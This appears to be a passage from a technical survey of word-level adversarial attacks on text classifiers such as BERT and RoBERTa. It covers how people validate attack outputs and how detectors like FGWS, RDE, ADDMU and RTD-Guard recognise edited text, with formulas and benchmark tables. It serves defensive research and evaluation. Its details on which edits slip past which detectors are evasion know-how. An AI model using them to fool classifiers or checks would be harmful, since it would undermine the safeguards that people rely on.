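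The volunteers in this study labelled no unedited reviews, so we can't tell how many of the mismatches came from the attack rather than from ordinary disagreement about what a review means. They did not judge grammar, and they saw none of the entailment examples, where a single word often matters more. When Jin and colleagues had people label TextFooler's output, the labels of original and edited texts agreed 92% of the time on film reviews but only 85% on SNLI. The question about similarity was also lenient. Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ.

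Dyrmishi and colleagues included the missing control. Their participants gave the correct label to 71.86% of adversarial reviews and 88.78% of untouched ones. The paper concludes that people would put 28.14% of the adversarial examples in a different class, but they also put 11.22% of the originals in the wrong class. Suppose that readers make mistakes equally often on both kinds of text, and let $v$ be the share of adversarial examples whose correct label survived. Then

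$$0.7186 = 0.8878\,v + 0.1122\,(1-v),$$

which gives $v \approx 0.78$. On this estimate about 22% of the examples were invalid. It is rough, because a garbled review with no clear sentiment will also get the wrong label about half the time.

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) ran four attacks on 170 IMDB reviews, using a classifier based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Three or four people rated the sentiment of each text on a five-point scale, and the researchers used the average rating to judge whether the sentiment had survived. The attacks differed a great deal in how well they preserved it.

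| Attack | Answers with the correct label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Successful examples that kept their sentiment (Mozes and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic, fast variant | 84.2% | 86% |
| Particle swarm with HowNet | 63.5% | 82% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 82% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 93% |

The genetic attack did fairly well in both studies, probably because its rules are strict. The HowNet candidates that gave the swarm its high success rates also changed the sentiment more often. Participants in the first study did little better than guessing on BAE's examples. Both attacks look better in the second study, probably in part because of review length. The first study used reviews of at most 50 words, while an average IMDB review has 229, and the unchanged words in a longer review can still make its sentiment clear.

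Mozes and colleagues also had people rate the failed attempts. The sentiment survived in 98% of the genetic attack's failures and 97% of BAE's, compared with 86% and 82% of their successes. The reviews on which the attacks failed may have been clearer to begin with, but a search, like a trained policy, can also succeed by changing a text's correct label. Checking a random sample of all edited texts would therefore overstate how often successful attacks preserve meaning, so the sample has to come from the successes.

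### How far success falls under stricter rules

Morris and colleagues took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset, showed each one next to its original, and had ten people rate whether the changes "preserve the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They set 4 as the minimum for a valid example. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, so both fell short. The gap between them is less informative, because the two had attacked different victim models.

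They also ran the texts through LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker. It found more errors in the edited text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "a" before a plural ("a grates, lanky flick"). Across 3,115 examples, cases of this error rose from 20 to 294.

The researchers then rebuilt TextFooler with thresholds based on what people accepted. A replacement needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word (1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction), the edited text needed at least 0.98 to the original text, and no edit could add a grammar error. They tested both versions on BERT:

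| Data | Meaning score, before | Meaning score, after | Success, before | Success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in attack success. Removing it brought success on IMDB back up to 87.1%, while removing only the sentence-similarity rule raised it to 45.0% and removing only the grammar check raised it to 15.0%. A more thorough search didn't help much. On film-review sentences, a genetic search under the same strict rules succeeded on 12.0% of texts and needed 4,432 queries per text, compared with 27 for TextFooler's greedy search.

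Strict thresholds also reject some good replacements, and the raters judged whether the meaning had survived, which is a harder test than whether the label had. The results therefore don't show that most of the original successes were invalid. An edit can change what a review says about a film and leave the review just as negative, so TextFooler can score 3.28 on meaning while readers still give 85.9% of its texts the correct label.

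The right test depends on the claim. To show that a classifier made a mistake, it is enough to check that the text's correct label hasn't changed. Phishing and fake news also have to convince a reader, so the stricter test is fairer for them, and by that test the attacks are much weaker than their published success rates suggest. Other studies support this. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) had people rate individual word replacements, with and without the surrounding text. For every attack in the study, they tended to disagree that the meaning survived. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) found that the output of most attacks is often unnatural and doesn't properly preserve the original label.

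### Faults that similarity scores let through

Singh and colleagues report no human ratings for GAversary, but they print some of its output. In one review, passion and tears "cascade over the screen", and the attack changed this to "over per screen". Any reader would notice the broken grammar, but the review is still positive, so the example is valid. In another, the attack changed "figures" in "figures from the real-life story" to "numerals", which is a synonym for the wrong sense of "figures".

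All three attacks in that comparison replaced proper nouns and abbreviations in news items. "Melbourne" became other Australian cities, and initials became other initials. GAversary also changed "Congress Passes Bill" to "Senate Passes Bill", which the paper calls subtle, although the Senate is only one chamber of Congress. Singh and colleagues suggest that these swaps happen because the attacks rely on embedding similarity alone, and the names of different cities have similar embeddings. The swaps rarely matter for topic classification, because a sports report is still a sports report if Melbourne becomes Sydney, but in a fact-checking task they could make a true claim false.

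Antonyms and negation do more damage in sentiment tasks. Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen attempts by the original TextFooler, and several have this fault. "Beautifully articulated portrayals" became "terribly jointed portrayals". In a review of a film that dares us to say why something is "impossible", that word became "conceivable". In a review that called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable", "hardly memorable" became "just memorable", and the classifier went from 84% confidence in "negative" to 99.8% in "positive".

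Counter-fitted embeddings should keep such words apart, but the adjustment can only separate pairs that its word lists identify as antonyms. "Hardly" and "just" are not antonyms in a dictionary. One of them simply happens to negate the adjective that follows. A tighter distance limit would remove more of these cases. For embeddings $u$ and $w$ of length 1,

$$\lVert u-w\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,w),$$

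so the cosine threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of about 0.45. Alzantot's genetic attack allows 0.5, which would be a cosine of 0.875. Morris and colleagues give its threshold as 0.75, which is what the formula yields if 0.5 is the squared distance. Either way, the attack permits replacements that people on average did not accept.

A sentence encoder has a different weakness. When 19 of 20 words are unchanged, it rates the two texts as very similar whether the twentieth word was replaced with a synonym or an antonym. The Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, has a correlation of 0.78 with human similarity ratings on a standard benchmark. But that benchmark includes pairs with little in common, while an attack produces only near-identical pairs, so this correlation is weak evidence that the encoder can detect a lost negation. Still, *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*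 (2020) found this encoder effective as a constraint, and found BERTScore, which compares two texts word by word using BERT's representations, nearly ineffective.

### When a missed example is not an attack

The victim's confidence on the "just memorable" sentence is 99.8%, higher than on the original. A simple explanation is that the sentence became more favourable, but the result would look like an impressive evasion to anyone testing a detector based on that confidence.

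Yin and colleagues measured how common such cases are. They had people relabel texts by TextFooler and BAE, with three workers per text, and compared the texts that their detector caught with those it missed. The detector, ADDMU, looks for signs that the victim is unsure of its prediction. The last column below is a calculation from their figures:

| Data and attack | Label changed, caught | Label changed, missed | Detection rate, all examples | Detection rate, valid examples |
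|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, TextFooler | 12.9% | 36.0% | 67.1% | 73.5% |
| SST-2, BAE | 13.6% | 59.7% | 45.9% | 64.5% |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 21.1% | 41.1% | 78.7% | 83.2% |
| Yelp, BAE | 22.9% | 42.5% | 72.5% | 77.9% |

Out of every 1,000 adversarial examples from BAE on SST-2, the detector catches 459 and misses 541. Removing the texts whose label changed leaves 397 of the caught and 218 of the missed, which raises the detection rate from 45.9% to about 64.5% (397 out of 615).

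On SST-2, BAE is harder to detect than TextFooler by 21 percentage points across all examples, but by only nine points across valid ones. More than half of BAE's apparent advantage therefore came from texts that the victim model had classified correctly. For every 1,000 examples, the detector still missed 218 valid ones by BAE and 211 by TextFooler.

These corrected rates are estimates. Yin and colleagues don't say how many texts they had relabelled, and they report no control group of untouched originals. The label changes in about 13% of caught SST-2 texts may be mostly ordinary disagreement, since readers in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study mislabelled 11% of originals. Rater error is unlikely to explain the 59.7% among missed texts. Yin and colleagues say that more than half of BAE's SST-2 examples had changed labels, but this is true only of the missed ones. The share across all of BAE's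 SST-2 examples is about 39%.

### A checking procedure

A tester can run the check in four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the successful adversarial examples. If the test involves a detector, sample the caught and the missed examples separately.
2. Mix in an equal number of untouched texts. These should come from different source texts, so that nobody sees two versions of the same one.
3. Have at least three people label each text without knowing which texts are edited or what the victim predicted. Include an "unclear" option, because a forced choice gives a garbled text the right label about half the time. Count an example as valid if a majority chooses the original label.
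4. If the claim is about meaning as well, show the raters each pair afterwards and ask whether the changes preserve the meaning. Don't ask whether the texts are similar.

The share of valid examples $v$ in a sample of $n$ texts has a 95% margin of error of about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{v(1-v)}{n}}.$$

If 80% of the texts are valid, the margin of error is 7.8 percentage points with 100 texts, 5.0 with 250 and 2.5 with 1,000. Adding raters makes each label more reliable but doesn't make up for having few texts. With 100 reviews, the 92.3% that Alzantot and colleagues found has a margin of error of up to about five percentage points, however many volunteers answered.

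Language models could do the relabelling much more cheaply, but the evidence on their reliability is mixed. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared a model's judgements with those of two people on whether 150 edited texts were equivalent to the originals. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The model agreed with each person (0.68 and 0.64) about as well as the two people agreed with each other (0.63).

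*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested model judges against 6,442 human-verified samples and found that they did only slightly better than chance on average and tended to overestimate the attacks' success. Those judges were deciding whether an attack had made a chat model misbehave, but a model that relabels adversarial text could also be fooled by the edits. Before relying on such a model, a tester should have people label part of the sample. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) provides a statistical test for whether the model can then replace the human labelers.

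The last step is to recompute the results. Suppose an attack succeeds on 1,600 of 2,000 texts, and raters find 200 of 250 sampled successes valid. The success rate then falls from 80% to 64%, with a margin of error of about four points. The same correction lowers the swarm's success rate in the study by Mozes and colleagues from 100% to 82%, BAE's from 43% to 35% and the genetic attack's from 38% to 33%. The corrected rates may be somewhat too low, because each search stopped at its first success and might have found a valid example had it continued. The tester also removes invalid texts from both the examples the detector caught and those it missed, as in the calculation for BAE, and reports the detection rate on the rest.

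## How detectors recognise edited text

A detector receives one text at a time and has no original to compare it with, so it relies on traces that an attack tends to leave. The substitute words may be rare or odd, the victim's prediction may change sharply when a few more words are changed, or the victim's internal representation of the text may be unusual. Depending on which trace it looks for, a detector may need the text alone, the victim's output probabilities, or the victim's internals.

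In the usual test, with equal numbers of adversarial and clean texts, a detector with a true positive rate $T$ and a false positive rate $F$ has

$$F_1 = \frac{2T}{1+T+F}.$$

By convention, researchers set the threshold so that $F = 0.1$. The highest possible F1 is then 95.2%, which a detector reaches by catching every edited text. Unless stated otherwise, the detection rates below are true positive rates at this threshold with BERT as the victim, so random guessing would score 10%.

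### Unusual wording

The simplest detector runs a language model such as GPT-2 over the text and flags it if the wording is too improbable. For a text with words $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right).$$

If the model gives every word a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. If an attack replaces one word with another that has a probability of 1/50,000, the perplexity rises to about 71 in a 20-word sentence but only to 52 in a 160-word review. Attacks on long reviews change more words, though usually a smaller share of them. Clean texts also vary a lot in perplexity.

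This detector needs no access to the victim and no adversarial examples, but it misses most attacks. In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022; not the Yoo who compared search methods) found that it caught 48.7% of TextFooler's examples on IMDB, 75.7% on AG-News and 31.7% on SST-2. Against BAE, the rates were 27.0%, 31.2% and 22.2%. BAE's candidates come from BERT and tend to fit the sentence, so a second language model scores them much like ordinary text.

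Frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS) looks for rare words. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) compared the words that attacks removed from IMDB reviews with the words they put in. The typical word that PWWS removed occurred about 1,000 times in the training data, and the typical substitute about 80 times. The gap was wider for an attack that replaced random words with random synonyms, at about 2,000 to 30. This gap therefore seems to come mostly from the available synonyms rather than from how an attack searches among them, since few synonyms of a common word are as common as the word itself.

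Write $\phi(w)$ for the natural logarithm of a word's count in the victim's training data. FGWS works as follows:

1. Select every word with $\phi(w) < \delta$.
2. For each one, list its WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours in an ordinary word embedding. Replace it with the most frequent of these, provided that this is more frequent than the word itself.
3. Submit the new text $x'$ to the victim. If $y$ is the class it predicted for the original input $x$, flag $x$ when $F_y(x) - F_y(x') > \gamma$.

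The genetic search found this text earlier: "The plot is dull, the acting is feeble and the gags seldom land with anyone." The victim gives it a 55% probability of "positive". This example uses $\delta = 5$, which selects words with fewer than about 150 occurrences, and $\gamma = 0.20$. The settings, counts and new probabilities are all invented.

| Word | Count | Most frequent candidate | Count |
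|---|---|---|---|
| feeble | 40 | weak | 2,000 |
| gags | 60 | jokes | 1,500 |
| seldom | 90 | often | 2,500 |

FGWS restores "weak" and "jokes", but it replaces the third word with "often" instead of "rarely", because an ordinary embedding places opposites close together and "often" is the more common word. The victim's probability of "positive" still falls from 0.55 to 0.18. This drop of 0.37 is large enough for FGWS to flag the text, which it can do without reconstructing the original exactly.

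A clean negative review might call the dialogue "stilted". If FGWS changes this to "awkward" and the victim's confidence falls from 95% to 93%, the review passes. In a clean positive review, FGWS might change "luminous" to "bright". If that lowers the victim's confidence from 92% to 66%, the drop is 0.26 and FGWS raises a false alarm.

FGWS needs one extra query to the victim model, the model's output probabilities, and word counts from its training data. Someone defending another party's classifier would have to estimate those counts from similar text. Mozes and colleagues chose $\delta$ using adversarial examples from a simple synonym attack, and set $\gamma$ so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of clean validation texts.

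FGWS, the detector from Mozes and colleagues, detected 76.4% of PWWS attacks on RoBERTa on IMDB and 65.6% on SST-2, with false positive rates of 9.3% and 11.4%. DISP, an earlier detector that trains one BERT network to find changed words and another to restore them, detected 66.2% and 59.6%. By replacing rare words, FGWS also raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the attacked IMDB reviews from 41.0% to 75.4%.

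FGWS does worse when the substitute words aren't rare. In the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues, its detection rate on IMDB was 88.2% against PWWS, which uses WordNet, and 62.1% against BAE. On SST-2, the rates were 79.9% and 34.7%, respectively.

### Fragile predictions

An attack usually needs several replaced words to work together, so changing some of them again should undo it. The prediction for a clean text depends on more of its words and should survive similar changes. Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, tested this on news items. When they hid 40% of the words at random, a small network still classified over 90% of the clean items correctly and recovered the correct label for about half of the adversarial ones. Random synonyms worked better than hidden words because they preserve more of the meaning.

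Their detector, RS&V, turns this into a vote:

1. Set aside the most frequent words, such as "the". Pick 60% of the text's words at random (80% for IMDB) and replace each with a random synonym from WordNet or a counter-fitted embedding.
2. Do this 25 times, submit all 25 versions to the victim and add up its raw scores for each class.
3. Flag the text if the class with the highest total differs from the victim's original prediction.

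RS&V's replacements can be rough and still recover the original prediction. For one news item about a browser flaw, TextFooler had moved the victim's prediction from science and technology (99.0%) to world news (54.2%). One of the versions that RS&V generated changed "puts users at risk" to "blue users at risk", but the vote still went to science and technology with 93.6%.

RS&V needs no training and no access to the victim model's internals, but it makes 25 extra queries per text. Ten would probably be enough, since accuracy levelled off at about that number. A bigger limitation is that the published method gives only a yes or a no, so an operator who wants fewer false alarms has no threshold to raise.

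For the same reason, Wang and colleagues report F1 without fixing the false positive rate. On IMDB, RS&V scored 95.4 against PWWS and 97.2 against TextFooler, while FGWS scored 88.2 and 93.2. On AG-News, RS&V scored 88.8 and 96.2, and FGWS scored 82.5 and 91.5. If the test used equal numbers of clean and adversarial texts, an F1 of 97.2 requires a false positive rate below 6%, so the IMDB result is strong.

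Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, disturb one word at a time. Let $y^*$ be the class that the victim predicts for the full text, and $g_y$ its logit for class $y$, which is the raw score before conversion to a probability. The word-level differential reaction (WDR) of word $x_i$ is

$$\text{WDR}(x_i) = g_{y^*}(x_{\setminus i}) - \max_{y \neq y^*} g_y(x_{\setminus i}),$$

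where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text with an unknown-word marker in place of $x_i$. A negative value means that hiding this one word changes the prediction.

In one example, a review calls a film "the worst trash I have ever seen" and later "a sick joke". The victim model's logit for "negative" is 6.89 higher than its logit for "positive". Hiding "worst" reduces this lead to 3.43, so the label stays the same. An attack changes "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", and the model switches to "positive" with a lead of 4.02. Hiding "tough" puts "negative" back ahead by 3.64, and hiding "silly" puts it ahead by 2.75. Hiding "absolutely", which the attack didn't change, still leaves "positive" ahead by 0.79.

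The detector sorts these values for all the words in a text and passes the list to a small classifier. Mosca and colleagues trained this classifier to separate adversarial from clean texts, using 3,000 texts, half of them adversarial. The detector therefore needs one query per word and a supply of adversarial examples.

On long texts, the detector also worked well against attacks it had not been trained on. The researchers trained it on PWWS attacks against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using IMDB reviews. It then caught 94.2% of new PWWS examples, 97.3% of TextFooler's and 96.3% of BAE's, with F1 scores of 92.1, 94.2 and 88.0 respectively.

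Detection was harder on short texts. On film-review sentences, the WDR detector caught 82.2% of BAE's examples and FGWS caught 18.5%, but the published F1 scores imply that WDR also flagged more than 40% of the clean sentences, compared with about 7% for FGWS. The likely reason, according to Mosca and colleagues, is that the prediction for a short text may depend on one or two words even when nobody has edited it, so that prediction is fragile too.

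*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) applies a similar test to the model's internal representation of the text. It masks the most important words, measures how far the representation moves, and passes the sequence of measurements to a recurrent network that classifies the text.

### Unusual internal representations

Before a classifier such as BERT assigns a class, it turns the text into a list of 768 numbers, which act as coordinates. Texts of the same class form a cluster. An adversarial text ends up in the wrong cluster, often near its edge.

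The Mahalanobis distance measures how far out a point lies. If $z$ is the representation of the text, and $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ are the mean and covariance of the training texts in the predicted class $c$, then

$$d^2(z) = (z - \mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma_c^{-1}\, (z - \mu_c).$$

The inverse covariance adjusts for the shape of the cloud. Suppose the cloud has two uncorrelated dimensions, with variances of 4 and 0.25. A point 2 units from the centre along the wide dimension has $d^2 = 4/4 = 1$, while a point the same distance away along the narrow one has $d^2 = 4/0.25 = 16$ and looks far more suspicious.

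In 768 dimensions this adjustment becomes unreliable. Yoo and colleagues found that the cloud has almost no width in some directions, with variances around $10^{-12}$, and dividing by such numbers turns tiny errors into huge distances. Outliers in the training data also pull the mean and covariance away from the bulk of the points. Their method, robust density estimation (RDE), deals with the two problems in turn:

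1. Use kernel principal component analysis, which can follow curved patterns in the data, to reduce the 768 numbers to the 100 that explain the most variation.
2. For each class, search for the subset of training points, slightly more than half of them, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. These points form the dense core of the cloud. Compute the mean and covariance from them alone.
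3. Flag a new text if it has a low probability under a normal distribution with this mean and covariance.

RDE needs the victim's internal representations and its training data, so only someone who holds the model can use it. In return it requires no adversarial examples and no extra queries. Fitting it took about 25 seconds. The table gives detection rates from the benchmark, where "Mahalanobis" is the distance without either correction:

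| Detector | IMDB: TextFooler | IMDB: PWWS | IMDB: BAE | SST-2: TextFooler | SST-2: PWWS | SST-2: BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 48.7% | 37.8% | 27.0% | 31.7% | 29.2% | 22.2% |
| FGWS | 84.6% | 88.2% | 62.1% | 60.8% | 79.9% | 34.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 86.3% | 75.7% | 81.8% | 33.3% | 23.2% | 32.6% |
| RDE | 96.6% | 87.8% | 93.8% | 66.1% | 54.3% | 48.0% |

Most of RDE's advantage comes from reducing the number of dimensions. Against TextFooler, that step alone raised the detection rate from 86.3% to 96.3% on IMDB and from 33.3% to 61.3% on SST-2. Removing the outliers added another 0.3 points on IMDB and 4.8 on SST-2.

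RDE had the highest AUC in 29 of the 30 combinations of dataset, attack and victim model that Yoo and colleagues tested. The exception was PWWS on SST-2, where FGWS had an AUC of 86.7 and RDE had 86.6. Detectors with such similar AUCs can still perform very differently at a particular threshold. At a false positive rate of 10%, FGWS caught 79.9% of the adversarial examples and RDE caught only 54.3%.

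The benchmark also includes the strict version of TextFooler that Morris and colleagues built to match what readers accept. On IMDB, its stricter rules cut the perplexity test's detection rate from 48.7% to 24.5%, while RDE's rate rose from 96.6% to 98.8%. Edits that preserve the meaning better are harder to detect from the wording, but they don't make the victim model's representation of the text look more normal.

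In *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023) drop the assumption that each cloud follows a normal distribution. Their detector, LAROUSSE, uses the halfspace-mass depth. Imagine cutting the cloud in two with a random flat surface and counting the share of training points on the same side as the new text. The depth is the average share over many cuts:

$$D(z) = \mathbb{E}_H\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{z_i \in H\}\right],$$

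where $H$ is the side that contains $z$ and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the training points of the predicted class. Take five training points at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a line, with a cut midway between each pair of neighbours. For a new point at 3, the shares are 4/5, 3/5, 3/5 and 4/5, so its depth is 0.70. For a point at 5 they are 4/5, 3/5, 2/5 and 1/5, so its depth is 0.50. LAROUSSE averages over 10,000 random directions, drawing 32 training points for each, and flags texts with a low depth. It needs the same access as RDE but no covariance matrix.

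Colombo and colleagues tested it on nine attacks and three datasets. Most of the attacks are greedy, several edit characters, and one is genetic. The table gives the averages for two victims, with the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 90% of adversarial texts:

| Detector | BERT: AUC | BERT: false positives | RoBERTa: AUC | RoBERTa: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (GPT-2) | 76.1 | 58.4% | 77.7 | 56.0% |
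| Mahalanobis, last layer | 88.8 | 49.7% | 89.9 | 44.1% |
| Mahalanobis, logits | 90.1 | 32.3% | 90.0 | 31.9% |
| LAROUSSE, last layer | 92.0 | 32.1% | 93.4 | 29.0% |

LAROUSSE had the highest average AUC, but the Mahalanobis distance comes close to it on false positives when it uses the victim's logits instead of the last layer. The baseline also seems to be the plain distance with an ordinary mean and covariance, without RDE's corrections. The results therefore don't establish that LAROUSSE is better than RDE. (The printed formula for the distance omits the inverse of the covariance matrix, presumably by mistake.)

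Individual results differed widely from the averages. On SST-2, the false positive rate ranged from under 10% for the strict version of TextFooler to over 70% for a character-level attack by Pruthi and colleagues. For some attacks on IMDB, drawing a different random set of clean reviews changed the rate by more than 30 points, so a test on one set of clean texts is weak evidence for a low false positive rate.

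Colombo and colleagues note that their depth score has no gradient for an attacker to follow. This gives little protection against genetic search or reinforcement learning, because neither needs a gradient from the detector.

### Uncertainty

The detector that needs the least computation flags texts on which the victim model has low confidence, such as the crude text in the Cisco example. It measures confidence by the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the predicted class, and needs no extra queries. It catches attacks that stop as soon as the label changes, but a longer search can evade it. ADDMU, the detector by Yin and colleagues, therefore tests whether confidence stays high when either the model or the text changes slightly.

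Model uncertainty comes from dropout, which switches off random parts of a neural network. Developers normally use it only in training, but ADDMU leaves it on and runs the same text through the victim $N_m = 10$ times, switching off each unit with a probability of 20%. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability of class $i$ in run $j$, $\bar p_i$ is its mean over the runs and $K$ is the number of classes, then

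$$\text{MU}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{1}{N_m}\sum_{j=1}^{N_m}(p_{ij} - \bar p_i)^2.$$

For a two-class victim whose probability of "positive" alternates between 0.6 and 0.9, MU is 0.0225. If it alternates between 0.95 and 0.97, MU is 0.0001.

Data uncertainty keeps the model fixed and masks random words in the text. For $N_d$ masked copies $x_1, \dots, x_{N_d}$ and the originally predicted class $y$,

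$$\text{DU}(x) = \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{j=1}^{N_d}\big(1 - p_y(x_j)\big).$$

For sentiment and topic tasks, ADDMU uses 100 copies, 25 each with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the words masked. For entailment, it uses 25 copies with 10% masked.

The two numbers have different scales, so ADDMU converts each to a p-value, the share of clean texts that have at least as much uncertainty. Fisher's method then combines the p-values $q_m$ and $q_d$ into

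$$X = -2\,(\ln q_m + \ln q_d).$$

If the text is clean and the two p-values are independent, $X$ follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. (The paper leaves out the factor of −2, which doesn't affect the ranking of texts.) Suppose 5% of clean texts have at least as much model uncertainty as a given text, and 2% have at least as much data uncertainty. Then $X = 13.8$, and the combined p-value is about 0.008, which is stronger evidence of editing than either p-value alone.

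The two measures are probably not independent, because both come from the same victim model and the same text. A combined p-value of 0.008 therefore doesn't guarantee a false positive rate of 0.8%. This isn't a problem if the tester sets the threshold by running the detector on clean texts.

ADDMU requires dropout to be switched on inside the victim model, although Yin and colleagues describe it as working only on the model's output. A commercial interface would normally allow only the masking half of the method. The full method runs the victim model 110 more times per text, and Yin and colleagues tuned its settings on adversarial examples from the validation set.

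They also included two attacks that edit characters, TextBugger and the one by Pruthi and colleagues:

| Detector | SST-2: TextFooler | TextBugger | Pruthi | AG-News: TextFooler | TextBugger | Pruthi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 31.2% | 30.8% | 29.7% | 76.1% | 74.0% | 31.0% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 64.0% | 72.3% | 53.2% | 95.2% | 95.6% | 75.7% |
| RDE | 62.9% | 72.4% | 41.4% | 96.0% | 96.1% | 77.4% |
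| ADDMU | 67.1% | 73.3% | 55.9% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 96.7% |

ADDMU had the highest detection rate in every column, but five of its six leads over the maximum softmax probability were four points or less. The victim model already computes that probability, while ADDMU needs 110 extra runs. Those runs improve detection only slightly on SST-2, but they raise the rate by 21 points for Pruthi's attack on AG-News. On entailment pairs from SNLI, ADDMU caught 68.9% of TextFooler's examples, compared with 56.7% for the maximum softmax probability.

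Which half of ADDMU catches more edited text depends on the task. Against TextFooler on AG-News, data uncertainty alone caught 98.9% and model uncertainty alone caught 82.0%. On SNLI, model uncertainty caught more, at 65.1% against 59.6%. Masking even a word or two of a short SNLI hypothesis can change whether it follows from the premise, so the masked copies are probably poor neighbours of the original.

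Studies differ on whether character edits are easier to detect than word replacements. Yin and colleagues saw no obvious difference, while Colombo and colleagues found word-level attacks harder to detect on average. Neither group compared its detector with an ordinary spellchecker, the natural baseline when the edits are typos.

### Replaced words

RTD-Guard, which Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, published in March 2026, starts with a model that has already learned to spot substituted words. Its developers trained that model, ELECTRA, as one half of a pair. A generator hides about 15% of the tokens in a text and fills the gaps with plausible alternatives. A second network, the discriminator, then judges for every token whether it is original or a replacement. An attacker who swaps words for synonyms does much the same as the generator, so Zhu and colleagues use the discriminator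 without any further training:

1. Run the discriminator over the text to get a replacement probability for each token.
2. Mask the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. Submit the original and the masked version to the victim. If $c$ is the class it predicts for the original $x$ and $x^m$ is the masked version, compute $S = (F_c(x) - F_c(x^m))^2$.
4. Flag the text if $S$ exceeds 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 0.3 in the victim's confidence.

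In one example, a news item describes a phishing email that targeted a "fraud squad chief". The attack replaced these words with "hoax battalion leiter", which changed the victim's prediction from science and technology (97%) to world news (54%). The discriminator flagged the new words and an unchanged "chief" elsewhere in the text. When these tokens were masked, the victim again predicted science and technology, with 96% probability. That left at most 4% for world news, so $S$ was at least $(0.54 - 0.04)^2 = 0.25$.

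Masking can restore the original prediction without removing every edit. In a sports item with 11 changed words, the five masks covered fewer than half of them, but the victim model's prediction still changed from science and technology (63%) back to sports (98%). Deleting the suspicious tokens or replacing them with a language model's suggestions gave nearly the same detection rates as masking.

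Finding the right tokens to mask is the harder part. GradMask, an earlier detector, also masks words and measures the change in the victim's confidence, but it uses the victim's gradients to pick the words that most influence the prediction. These tend to be the edits in an adversarial text, but in a clean review they are words such as "superb", and masking several of them also changes the prediction. When Zhu and colleagues masked more words, GradMask's F1 fell because it flagged more clean texts, while RTD-Guard's stayed level or improved. RTD-Guard's discriminator ranks words by how badly they fit the context, and in clean text the worst fits are mostly names and rare terms that carry little of the sentiment or topic.

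The comparison by Zhu and colleagues is the most recent one here to set these approaches side by side. It uses the benchmark examples that Yoo and colleagues published, and the last column gives the total time for 2,444 news items on one graphics card:

| Detector | AG-News: TextFooler | AG-News: BAE | IMDB: TextFooler | IMDB: BAE | Yelp: TextFooler | Yelp: BAE | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
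| Perplexity | 69.5% | 23.0% | 43.9% | 23.7% | 39.8% | 17.8% | 123 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.3% | 68.3% | 86.5% | 82.1% | 33.8% | 41.2% | 41 |
| FGWS | 82.4% | 65.0% | 84.6% | 62.1% | 84.7% | 62.4% | 78 |
| RDE | 95.8% | 89.6% | 96.6% | 93.1% | 95.8% | 90.4% | 64 |
| WDR | 96.5% | 91.4% | 97.6% | 95.9% | 98.2% | 96.6% | 384 |
| GradMask | 95.4% | 90.6% | 95.7% | 92.3% | 98.8% | 96.7% | 168 |
| RTD-Guard | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 35 |

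RTD-Guard is ahead in all six columns, and on every dataset its lead is larger against BAE than against TextFooler. BAE's substitutes fit the sentence well, but they come from a model much like ELECTRA's generator, and the discriminator was trained on that kind of replacement. The study also tested PWWS and the strict TextFooler, and across all four attacks RTD-Guard had the best AUC in 11 of 12 combinations of attack and dataset. RDE did better on IMDB reviews attacked by the strict TextFooler, where it caught 98.7% and RTD-Guard caught 96.3%.

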